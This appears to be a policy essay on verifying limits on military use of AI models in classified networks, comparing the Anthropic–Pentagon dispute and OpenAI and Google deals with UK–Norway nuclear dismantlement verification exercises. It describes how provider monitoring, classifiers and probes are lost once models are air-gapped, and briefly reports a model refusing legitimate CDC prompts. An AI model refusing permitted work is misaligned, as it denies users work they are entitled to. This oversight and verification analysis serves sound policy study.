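# Verifying limits on AI use inside classified operations

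## What an AI provider can see once its model is on a classified network

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now run commercial AI models on classified networks, the closed computer systems that hold their secret work. Some of the companies that make these models, called providers, want usage restrictions, which are contract or policy rules that forbid certain uses. The two restrictions that have caused the most trouble in the United States concern mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that pick and attack targets without human control. Verifying a usage restriction means finding out whether the government follows it. Almost all the evidence is inside the classified network, where the provider normally cannot look, and the government has ordinary military reasons for keeping the provider out.

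One example comes from the war in Iran. On February 28, 2026, the first day of US operations, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. Amnesty International reported more than 150 dead, including at least 120 children. Reuters later put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers and described the United States as the likely attacker, in a story that the South China Morning Post ran under the headline *Trump casts doubt on US striking Iran school on war's first day* (2026). In June, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, 2026).

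He had reason to wonder, because US Central Command was choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, a platform from the defence contractor Palantir that uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them. The command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but no public evidence ties Claude to the school. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by analysts at Fudan University, found too little material available to blame any AI system. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that the military had not adequately updated after the site changed.

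Amodei also told Bloomberg that the strike had not broken Anthropic's policies, because he thought the principle that "a human makes the final decision" had held. The Next Web objected that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether the principle was obeyed. This objection is a little too strong, because Amodei could reasonably believe that an officer approved each target, based on what the Pentagon has told Anthropic and how the military normally authorises strikes. But he is then taking the Pentagon's word, and when a provider relies on its customer's word, nobody outside has verified that the customer followed the usage restriction.

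### Networks, parties and safeguards

Only people with a security clearance may use a classified network. The work on it can include mission planning and weapons targeting, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post from February 2026. Some of these networks are also air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or to the provider's own systems. When a member of the public sends a request to a chatbot, it goes to servers the provider controls, and the provider can log it, scan it and cut the user off. On an air-gapped network, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are stored on machines inside the network, and neither requests nor answers leave it.

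Often a contractor called an integrator builds the provider's model into a larger system, as Palantir did when it built Claude into Maven. The integrator's software determines which data reach the model and what happens to its answers, so even a complete transcript of the model's exchanges might not show what an analyst did next.

A model's safety stack is the set of safeguards its provider puts around it. One is refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down certain requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so they go wherever the model goes. The stack also includes classifiers, which are separate programs that sort requests or answers into categories such as permitted and forbidden, and monitoring tools that record the results. Whoever runs these programs controls what they record, so a provider that hands over the weights and leaves the monitoring to its customer loses its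 own view of how the model is used.

Arms-control specialists have had a similar problem with nuclear warheads, which a state may agree to dismantle but will not let foreigners examine. They call the party with the secret the host and the party that wants assurance the inspector. Here the host is the military or intelligence customer, and the inspector could be the provider or an independent third party acting for the provider, Congress or the public.

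The inspector's task is verification, which is easy to confuse with prevention and enforcement. Prevention makes a forbidden use impossible or at least harder. A model that refuses to compile dossiers on citizens prevents something, though nobody outside the network may ever learn of the refusal. Enforcement, such as ending the contract or going to court, follows a breach and depends on somebody learning of it first. Amodei's difficulty in June was with verification, but public argument about military AI has concentrated on prevention and enforcement, on whether a company may say no and what the government may do to it in return.

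### The dispute of 2026

Much of what is public about Anthropic's position on classified networks came out because the company went to court. In late 2024, it put Claude on a Palantir platform cleared for data up to "secret". By public accounts, that made Claude the first large language model to operate inside classified systems, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions at the time, and while they were in force its counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to Judge Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026).

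The dispute began in the autumn of 2025 over a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every contract through which the department obtains AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

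Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons on different grounds. He argued that the law has not caught up with AI surveillance, because agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous systems. He allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and offered to work on the research.

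The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing. It objected to a supplier setting terms stricter than the law. A senior official told Axios, as quoted in Scientific American, that the restrictions left a "considerable gray area" and that the department could not negotiate each use separately. Peter Asaro, a campaigner against military robots, told the magazine that this complaint could mean either that surveillance really is impossible to define in the age of AI or that officials want the forbidden uses and would rather not say so.

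On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel supply without the restrictions. The designation legally shuts a company out of sensitive defence systems on the ground that an adversary might sabotage them through its products. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the designation. Because the Pentagon had six months, Claude was still available to the military when the missile hit Minab a day later.

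OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified use on February 27. It said publicly that Anthropic should not receive the label and that it had asked the government to offer every lab the same terms. The government formally applied the label in early March, under two statutes. On March 4, the day the notice arrived, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still writing to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation in September. Before either ruling, on May 1, the Pentagon had named eight companies with agreements to deploy on its classified networks, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

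### What each provider can observe

Three deployment arrangements are known in enough detail to compare.

| Arrangement | Who runs the safeguards outside the model | What the provider can observe | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, through Palantir and other partners | The government and its contractors | No prompts and no monitoring results | Court record, which the government did not contradict |
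| OpenAI's models in a classified cloud | OpenAI | Enough to check its limits, OpenAI states; no details published | OpenAI's own announcement |
| Google's models through an interface for software | Unclear; Google reportedly must help adjust filters when asked | Not public | Press reports; Google has confirmed the form of access |

The evidence on Claude is the best of the three. In March 2026 Anthropic filed a declaration, made under penalty of perjury, by Ramasamy, the executive who built its national-security deployment team. According to AIChief's summary, he said Anthropic loses all access to Claude once it is inside an air-gapped system that a contractor manages for the government. In a passage that AI News (2026) reproduced, he wrote that there is no back door or remote "kill switch".

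Anthropic repeated the point to the appeals court in April. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), citing its evidence appendix, states that the company cannot "operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" once a partner has deployed the model. (A probe reads a model's internal activity while the model runs.) The company cannot log in, push an update, or directly see how the military uses the model, so it can influence that use only before operational deployment.

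A company accused of plotting sabotage has every reason to say it is powerless, so Anthropic's statements alone deserve limited weight. They are more credible because the government and its contractors, who run the networks in question, could have produced evidence of a hidden connection but did not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic lacks such access. Admitting this also goes against Anthropic's interest, because it means that only a contract backs the restrictions for which the company risked its government business.

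According to the court's order, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, has a reduced safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores. At least some government systems therefore already record data that might be relevant to a usage restriction, but the data stays with the government. Getting access to these records is an easier problem than having no records at all. Their usefulness is hard to judge, though, because the order does not specify which risks the scores measure or how long they are kept.

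*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a quite different arrangement, a cloud-only deployment with a safety stack that OpenAI itself runs. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over that stack and will run and update the classifiers, with cleared employees involved. It expects this to let it "independently verify" that the government respects its limits. OpenAI presented the arrangement as an improvement on rivals that had relied mainly on usage policies. That fairly described Anthropic's position, since the court later called the policy on Claude a purely contractual limit.

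It is unclear whether OpenAI can verify its limits. At signing, the company wrote in the future tense and did not explain what its classifiers report, whether the reports leave the classified cloud, or who may read them. If results reach only a few cleared employees who may not discuss them, the company as a whole may know little more than Anthropic does. In an internal memorandum published by The Information and recounted in the court's order, Amodei dismissed the OpenAI safety layer as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, and the excerpts in the order offer no technical argument.

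OpenAI also treats cloud deployment itself as a safeguard. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, at the "edge" of the network, and the contract does not cover that. This seems a sound way to prevent that use, but it does not restrict a model in a data centre that helps rank targets for officers to approve. That is roughly the use that the Minab strike brought to public attention.

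Google's agreement is the least well documented. Reuters relayed its terms in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), from a report that cited one unnamed person. The contract reportedly allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It reportedly also includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and provides that Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. In an earlier version of the story, published in The Jerusalem Post, Reuters said it could not verify the report. The deal itself is better established. A Pentagon official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), and Google confirmed that it had amended its contract.

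Google told Reuters that it was providing API access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure". An API, or application programming interface, lets the customer's software send requests to a model on another machine. In an ordinary commercial setting, the operator of that machine can record the requests. On a classified system, Google might own the hardware but have no right to read what passes through it, and whether it has that right is unclear from public accounts. Google must reportedly help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The filters may therefore have changed since the contract was signed, and an inspector would need to know their current state. OpenAI, by contrast, claims final control over its own safety settings and filters.

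### The fear of a vendor's switch

The Pentagon has worried that providers could do too much under the same arrangements. In the March 2 memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Government lawyers told the court in California that the department need not tolerate a risk to critical systems "at pivotal moments", according to AI News. Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to telephone the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. Anthropic denies ever seeking an approval role in operations and says in its brief that it offered contract language disclaiming one.

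The government's claim that Anthropic could control a deployed model remotely did not hold up in the litigation. A deployed model is static, and replacing it means supplying a new one, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before they approve it. By the summer the government had narrowed its argument to the possibility that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery. Judge Lin answered that any provider of a "black box" model could be suspected of the same thing.

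The more modest concern that a model's training can make it refuse legitimate prompts holds up better. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Nobody at Anthropic had intervened, and the company and its partners fixed the problem once they heard of it. For an officer in the middle of an operation, a refusal caused by training is as inconvenient as one the vendor triggers deliberately. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer wrote the statement for the America First Policy Institute, which took the Pentagon's side.

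Verification should keep monitoring separate from the power to block requests. A monitor that can block requests gives the host a military reason to reject the monitor, probably even if the provider promises never to use that power. The reduced safeguard on Claude Gov is already less threatening because it can only record.

Even a request for information can cause alarm, however. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Scientific American reported that the question immediately alarmed the Pentagon. In his memorandum, Michael appears to cite the same episode among the grounds for the designation, writing that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found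 no record of what the executive's concern had been and no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. There was no agreed procedure for asking such questions, and the Pentagon took this one as a challenge to the mission.

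## How the UK–Norway exercises checked a dismantlement that inspectors could not watch

Nuclear arms-control researchers have practised putting questions about secret work to the people doing it, which Anthropic and the Pentagon had not worked out how to do by January 2026. Between 2008 and 2010 the United Kingdom and Norway ran three exercises in which one side pretended to prepare or carry out the dismantling of a nuclear bomb, and the other worked on confirming it without watching. The two governments, which called their collaboration the UK–Norway Initiative, published accounts of what failed as well as what worked, and an independent observer wrote another.

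### Why inspectors may not see a warhead

A warhead's design is a national secret. The amount, composition and position of its fissile material (the plutonium or uranium that sustains the explosion) are especially sensitive, according to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010) by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo. They wrote for VERTIC, a London research group that was the UK–Norway initiative's independent observer. Letting inspectors use a radiation detector is also risky, because British researchers had concluded that someone could work out the design from the raw readings.

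The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons adds a legal barrier. It forbids nuclear-armed members to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and forbids those states to accept such help. If a Norwegian inspector learned how a British warhead works, both countries could be in breach, so even a host that fully trusted its inspectors could not open the casing for them. But the treaty also commits its members to work towards disarmament, and states without nuclear weapons will want evidence that a promised dismantlement took place.

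Researchers have developed several ways around this problem. An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that takes a secret measurement and releases only an agreed, unclassified answer, such as a green or red light. Managed access lets people without clearance into sensitive places under agreed procedures that hide what they may not see. A chain of custody is an unbroken record showing that nobody swapped or altered an item between checks.

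None of these necessarily solves the initialisation problem, the difficulty of showing that the item presented for inspection is what the host says it is. In the UK-Norway Initiative's report on its December 2011 workshop, the organisers describe this as the question of whether a supposed warhead in a box is "really a warhead in a box". A perfect chain of custody shows that the box at the end is the same one inspectors saw at the beginning, but it would not reveal that the host had put a dummy in it on the first day.

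### Torland, Luvania and the visit of December 2008

In 2005, Britain offered to work on verification with any state that had no nuclear weapons. Early in 2007, experts from four Norwegian laboratories met staff from the Ministry of Defence and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which runs Britain's warhead work, to plan a joint project. The planners swapped the two countries' roles to keep real secrets out of the exercises. Norway played the nuclear-armed host, the "Kingdom of Torland", and Britain played inspectors from the "Republic of Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons.

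In the scenario, Torland declared that it would dismantle its ten remaining "Odin" gravity bombs and invited Luvania to verify the process for one of them. The process would be complete when the bomb's pit, its fissile core, reached a monitored store. The planners set up a Norwegian nuclear site to represent a weapons laboratory and built a mock bomb containing cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that stood in for plutonium. Since the Norwegians had no warhead secrets, they had to decide what a nuclear power would hide.

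The first exercise, in December 2008, was a familiarisation visit. The inspectors toured the buildings and negotiated what they could do when they returned for the dismantlement. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009), the British arrived with a plan to find weak points in the chain of custody and propose a seal or a measurement for each. The Norwegians were more guarded, preferring to agree to things "in principle" and refer hard questions to a higher authority.

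Torland found it hard to tell a reasonable request from an attempt to learn more. For example, the inspectors asked to measure the bomb outside its container, arguing that a reading of the bomb would be better evidence than a reading of a closed box, which might hold something else. Torland suspected a ploy and refused. Cliff and colleagues report that the inspectors later admitted the suspicion was partly right, because they had also wanted longer to study the bomb's shape and casing.

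The teams negotiated a monitoring agreement, but it left too much out. The planners later filled some gaps with fictional meeting minutes, which many of the British players did not read. When the teams met again in June 2009, they still had to negotiate over site drawings, photographs, serial numbers and even the surfaces on which the inspectors could place seals.

### The inspection of June 2009

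The dismantlement took several days. The inspectors never watched anyone take the bomb apart, so they tried to control the space around the work. If a room holds nothing radioactive before the bomb goes in, and the inspectors check everything that comes out, the core must be either in the container where the host says it is or still in the room.

The inspectors began by sweeping the area with hand-held detectors for gamma rays and neutrons. Using both made it harder for the host to hide material behind shielding. From then on, they scanned every person, tool and container that crossed the boundary, except sealed containers that the host had declared to hold the weapon or its parts. After the dismantlement, they swept the area again in case anything had been left behind.

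The inspectors used seals to detect whether anyone had opened a container or used a door while they were away. The host supplied the seals and could have made duplicates, so the inspectors set glitter in adhesive on each one, creating a random pattern that would be hard to copy. They photographed the patterns and, in an office outside the high-security area, used their own software to flip between old and new photographs of the same seal. This method, called blink comparison, makes small differences easy to see.

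Cameras to cover the hours when no inspector was present were planned but not installed. The host agreed only to views that revealed nothing sensitive, such as ceilings and exits that nobody would use during the work. At the end of each day, the item went into a secured interim store.

The inspectors used the information barrier on the first container before the dismantlement began, and again after each stage. It showed only whether the declared radioactive material was present. All four readings confirmed that the imaginary plutonium was there. An ordinary detector was enough for the other containers, because measuring the radiation from a container with no radioactive material in it can't reveal anything secret. Once the inspectors had found that a container held no radioactive material, it could leave the area.

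Documents were the last kind of evidence. Torland gave the inspectors a partial, redacted history of the bomb with dates, signatures and serial numbers. It also let a few of them see the outer casing before the work started, so they could compare it with the papers. But a host can forge papers, so the inspectors wanted measurements to back them up.

Torland had its own protections. Its staff checked the visitors' identities, took away phones and watches, searched them with a metal detector and had them change clothes, a step the exercise only simulated. They covered sensitive objects with shrouds, marked out forbidden areas, supplied numbered notepads and read any notes before releasing them. The ban on outside items covered even paper tissues, although several inspectors had bad colds.

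### What went wrong, and why both teams were still confident

Some of the seals began to peel off the painted walls, and a seal that falls off by itself looks much like one that somebody has removed. Others were in such awkward places that the inspectors struggled to photograph the glitter, and they found vehicles almost impossible to seal. An employee who had not been briefed also disturbed the seals by pulling on a door, which imaginary camera footage then explained. The incident is a good argument for a second layer of monitoring, but it cannot show that a real camera would have caught him.

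The shrouds were a more fundamental problem because a shroud could have hidden a radioactive source or a shielded container for smuggling material out. The inspectors could not seal some of the shrouds because they covered tools that the staff needed for the dismantlement. In the UK-Norway Initiative's *Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2010), the two governments conceded that they had not yet found a solution.

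The host, Torland, also lost control of the inspectors. It had too few people to escort them and help with the technical work at the same time, so some inspectors were able to take measurements unsupervised. The agreement required Torland's staff to take every measurement, but Cliff and colleagues found that the inspectors took all of them because of a misunderstanding. Managed access is supposed to protect the host, but the staffing shortage and the misunderstanding removed part of that protection, even though the inspectors did not act in bad faith.

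The players also only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment used in the high-security area. Authentication proves to the inspector that the equipment's readings are accurate, and certification proves to the host that the equipment leaks no information. Since Torland supplied the equipment, a real inspector would have had good reason to insist on authentication.

The largest gap was that no measure in the exercise could prove the object was an Odin bomb, which is known as the initialisation problem. The information barrier only detected a material, so a suitable lump of that material in an empty casing would also have turned the light green. Several inspectors asked for more documents to close the gap. The chain of custody began at the entrance to the dismantlement facility, which was too late to help. Cliff and colleagues suggest starting it much earlier, perhaps by having inspectors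 watch a crew remove the warhead from its missile or aircraft. A warhead fitted to a weapon in service is more likely to be real than one that arrives in a container.

Despite all this, both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. The inspectors were confident only that the objects *declared* to be the bomb and its containers had gone through the declared process. Torland was satisfied that it had protected its secrets, although what its escorts had missed gave it reason to doubt this.

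Cliff and colleagues thought the inspectors could have only "some confidence" in the dismantlement itself, and that Torland's openness had helped to raise that rating. The UK–Norway planners also left out deliberate evasion, which an American field test had included in 1967. The 2009 exercise can therefore show that the procedures were workable and acceptable to both sides, but it does not measure how often they would catch a dishonest host.

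The players noticed moments when Torland could have diverted material. The two governments doubted that a host would take the risk, since it could not have predicted these opportunities and they were unlikely to recur. That argument is reasonable for a single visit but less reassuring for a long-running regime, in which the host can learn the inspectors' habits. The governments also warned that a state could exploit weaknesses in the seals over time.

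### The less helpful host of December 2010

The first two exercises had only light security because the Norwegian site was not a high-security one. For the third, the planners moved to a building on an AWE site in Britain, in a low-security area not used for real dismantlement. AWE's security staff made it feel like a weapons facility. The British now played Torland and the Norwegians played the inspectors, some of whom had experience of real inspections for the international chemical weapons watchdog.

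The task was smaller than in 2009. The inspectors had to make a familiarisation visit to a building that would receive the bomb, study the container and plan how to monitor it later. The planners told the host team to put security first, to act as though it had little experience of inspections, and to react to requests instead of offering help. They expected an argument and wanted to see how it would affect the inspection, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors*.

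On the first day, the Norwegians asked for a full briefing, drawings of the buildings and permission to confirm the location by GPS. Torland refused to provide the drawings because it considered the layout part of the site's physical security, and it allowed nobody to take GPS readings. It would not describe how the container was built, since the container helped to protect the bomb. The inspectors wanted to count all ten Odin bombs, but Torland would not reveal where it kept them. It worried that even a background radiation reading might reveal what went on in the building.

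Torland also limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors, citing rules on explosives and radiation. The scenario did include those rules, but the host also wanted short visits by small groups because they were easier to manage. An inspector at such a site who is told that a limit is for health and safety has little way to tell whether it serves safety or the host's convenience.

The time limit then led to a dispute over the meaning of "the facility". The inspectors thought it meant the room with the container, and they expected to spend 75 minutes there. Torland meant the whole building, including the area where visitors changed into protective clothing, and changing took up a good part of the visit.

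The exercise produced one promising procedure. Torland offered a batch of seals of an agreed type, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set to a laboratory and destroyed it in testing. A host that had tampered with the batch could not have known which seals would be tested. The host carried the other set in a clear bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in view until the staff applied the seals, but both sides lost sight of the bag at times.

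By the end of the visit, the inspectors had seen the container but could not identify the routes someone might use to divert material. They knew too little about the container to judge whether the seals or a detector would work on it. According to the initiative's first account, they completed their objectives, though with low confidence in the results. Its later paper, *Further research into the verification of nuclear warhead dismantlement* (2015), says that they did not develop a suitable inspection strategy. This seems the fairer assessment, since considering such a strategy was one of the main reasons for the visit.

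### Cooperation and agreed procedures

The comparison between the exercises suggests that the host's cooperation matters to an inspection but doesn't show how much, because the planners changed several things at once in 2010. The host's attitude changed, but so did the teams, the site and the task. The inspectors also had one brief visit instead of a tour followed by several days of monitoring, and less chance to get used to the site.

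The details are more persuasive than the overall comparison. In 2010 the inspectors could not plan properly because they did not know the building's layout, and they lost time because nobody had defined a word. A more forthcoming host would probably have fixed both problems by talking with them for an afternoon, but a clear written procedure could have fixed them even with an unfriendly host. The 2015 paper recognises the advantages of a cooperative host but similarly concludes that "only a set of agreed, unambiguous procedures" can guard against a change in either side's behaviour.

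The distinction matters because goodwill can mislead inspectors as well as help them. Relations grew warmer during the week in 2009, and the two governments welcomed this but warned that the teams needed to keep their professional detachment. A host that is cheating also has good reason to be friendly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed that confidence "could be easily disrupted". Delegates at the initiative's 2011 workshop expected real inspections to be more hostile than the cooperative version they had heard about.

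The Pentagon has already changed its mind about limits on military AI, turning against the usage restrictions it had accepted from Anthropic. An inspector who had relied on the host's original goodwill would have had no way to proceed. The lesson from the 2010 exercise is to settle the terms before deployment, including which questions the inspector may ask, who must answer them, and what counts as the system under inspection.

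Such terms need a rule for what happens when the host refuses a request. In 2009 Torland generally granted access unless it could find a security or proliferation reason to refuse. Its head of security disliked this and wanted the inspectors to justify each request. Cliff and colleagues favour explaining refusals, because inspectors will judge a shroud partly by the host's explanation of it, and unexplained restrictions make them suspicious. But the head of security had a point, because answers that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. The two governments suggested that a host might agree to requests only in principle until it has seen the whole list. This seems a sensible compromise, provided that the host must then give a final answer.

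According to the 2015 paper, inspectors will probably need several visits before they can write good procedures, and regulators will probably need time to approve changes to how a site works. VCDNP, a Vienna research centre, argues in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) that successful verification needs diplomatic skill as well as technical expertise. The exercises support this, since much of what went wrong in them came from wording, staffing or unread documents.

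### Was it a performance?

In June 2007, as the project was getting started, the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, told a conference in Washington that she wanted Britain to be a "disarmament laboratory" (speech reprinted in Butler, *UK Foreign Policy emphasizes Disarmament while MoD presses ahead with Renewing Trident*, 2007). This was awkward because Parliament had voted three months earlier to keep Britain's nuclear weapons, despite a rebellion by more than a quarter of the governing Labour Party's MPs. Kate Hudson, a leading anti-nuclear campaigner, welcomed the laboratory idea and called for action to follow (Hudson, *Where next on nuclear weapons?*, 2007).

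Tom Plant, who had helped to present the initiative's information-barrier research to other governments in 2016, made the fullest version of the criticism in *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019). He argued that verification research had let Labour's leaders offer something to the party's nuclear sceptics while keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. Britain did cut its arsenal, but it never submitted the cuts to verification. Plant estimated the research budget at £2–3 million a year, less than 0.01 per cent of spending on the nuclear weapons programme. That percentage looks too low, apparently because it compares one year of research with ten years of weapons spending. On his own figures the share is nearer 0.06 per cent, which is still very small.

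Plant also thought the joint work with Norway was modest compared with Britain's quieter work with the United States. In 2011, Britain and the United States rehearsed a dismantlement at a working British warhead facility, using real fissile material. He gave the British programme as a whole a "mixed scorecard", and thought more effort had gone into diplomacy than into serious technical progress.

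Defenders can answer that the exercises mainly produced understanding, and Plant concedes much of this. Norwegian participants told him that the 2010 exercise was a turning point because it convinced them that the security obstacles their British colleagues kept describing were real. Before the initiative, no nuclear-armed state had tried this kind of research with a state without nuclear weapons. The work also continued after the politicians who launched it left office. In 2017 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States practised monitoring the withdrawal of warheads from service at a former nuclear base in England. By October 2024 the same four countries had run another exercise at an American weapons laboratory that added continuous monitoring of nuclear sites, according to DSA, Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority.

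Ritchie (2022), in *Constructing verification*, argues that such research can never be purely technical. In Ritchie's view, presenting verification as a neutral engineering problem is itself political, because it treats disarmament as a contest between adversaries and makes it look less feasible than it is. Ritchie would put more weight on cooperation, transparency and consultation. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) describes a related approach, in which a state sets out to prove its own compliance to an international audience by following a detailed protocol, perhaps with independent observers. Both approaches depend on a host that wants to be believed, and the 2010 exercise shows how little inspectors may learn from a host with other priorities.

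Plant wanted Britain to counter the suspicion that its research was for show by explaining which future agreements the research was meant to serve, and by planning for inspectors when it designed new warhead facilities. He had noticed that officials were comfortable discussing warhead dismantlement in the distant future but became less so as the work approached a real commitment. A military customer that sponsors research on AI monitoring could be tested in the same way, by asking whether it will make room for the monitor on a network it actually uses.

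## Turning a usage restriction into a claim that can be checked

In its 2010 paper, the UK-Norway Initiative wrote that inspectors "can only confirm what has been declared". It gave the information barrier as an example. If Torland never reveals how much plutonium its bomb contains, nobody can set the detector to turn green only above a certain mass. A fuller declaration would let inspectors check more but would also reveal more, so the two governments wanted the host to weigh the lost secrecy against the gain in confidence.

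A usage restriction is a worse starting point for verification than Torland's declaration, which stated a fact about a box, because a restriction contains a promise not to do something anywhere on a network for years. Before anyone can check that promise, someone has to translate it into facts that the customer will declare and an inspector can test. How well that works depends on the restriction's wording, and the fullest published wording for a classified deployment is OpenAI's.

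### What the published clauses would require an inspector to know

OpenAI published its main clauses on February 28, 2026, and added two sentences on surveillance on March 2, after public criticism. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not formally signed the additions as of March 3.

The opening clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". Whether a purpose was lawful is a legal question, so an inspector could read every prompt and still not know whether anyone had broken the clause. The department's own lawyers answer that question first, often in secret. For example, agencies can buy the bulk data on Americans that worried Amodei, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Fortune (2026) that no law stops them from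 analysing it with AI. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, writes that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking these purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. No independent court has ruled on the purchases either.

The contract says the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. To check this, an inspector would need to know whether a person or the model directed the weapon, which its operators could observe, and whether any rule required human control in that case. The main place to look for such a rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09.

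The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its policy section sets no minimum level. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base against incoming attacks, and the directive does not cover cyber capabilities. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) concludes that the directive does not ban weapons that find and fire on targets without human involvement, and that broad human input into where and how to use them may satisfy its requirement for human judgment. If so, a weapon could choose its own targets without breaching OpenAI's clause. The red line OpenAI announced publicly is stricter, because it rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, so an inspector would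 have to be told which version to check.

The February text on surveillance forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". A programme breaches this only if no constraint applied to it, and nearly every government programme has some. The clause refers to authorities such as Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence gathering, and Laperruque names several dragnets that collected data on millions of people under that order. A programme with a stated foreign-intelligence purpose and a limit on how long it keeps records is arguably constrained, however many Americans' data it collects. Only officials who can read the programme's internal rules could determine whether it is.

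Under the March text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", so a breach now depends on intent, which the user and perhaps the user's superiors know. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent were Americans, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the caveat a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

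The other March sentence is an improvement. It covers "the procurement or use" of commercially acquired personal information, which the February text did not mention. But it prohibits only "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", and nothing OpenAI has published defines those words. Laperruque explains that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, and not searching through data it already has. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to an AI model that compiles dossiers on private citizens. (Carson co-founded a political committee that Anthropic partly funds.)

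The limit that would be easiest to check is not among the published clauses. OpenAI announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service. Because this limit restricts who may use the service, not what they may use it for, a list of accounts would largely confirm it. OpenAI said in its announcement that serving those agencies would require a new agreement, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "a follow-on modification" to the existing one, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract. Even if it is, Laperruque asks what would stop an intelligence agency from having another part of the department run its requests.

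### Who decides what the words mean

Tillipman (2026), a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that OpenAI's wording leaves interpretation to the government. The contract defines its limits by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets, so on this reading "consistent with applicable laws" adds no prohibition of its own. The government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", and any remedy for the contractor comes later. Tillipman contrasts this with Anthropic, which reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself.

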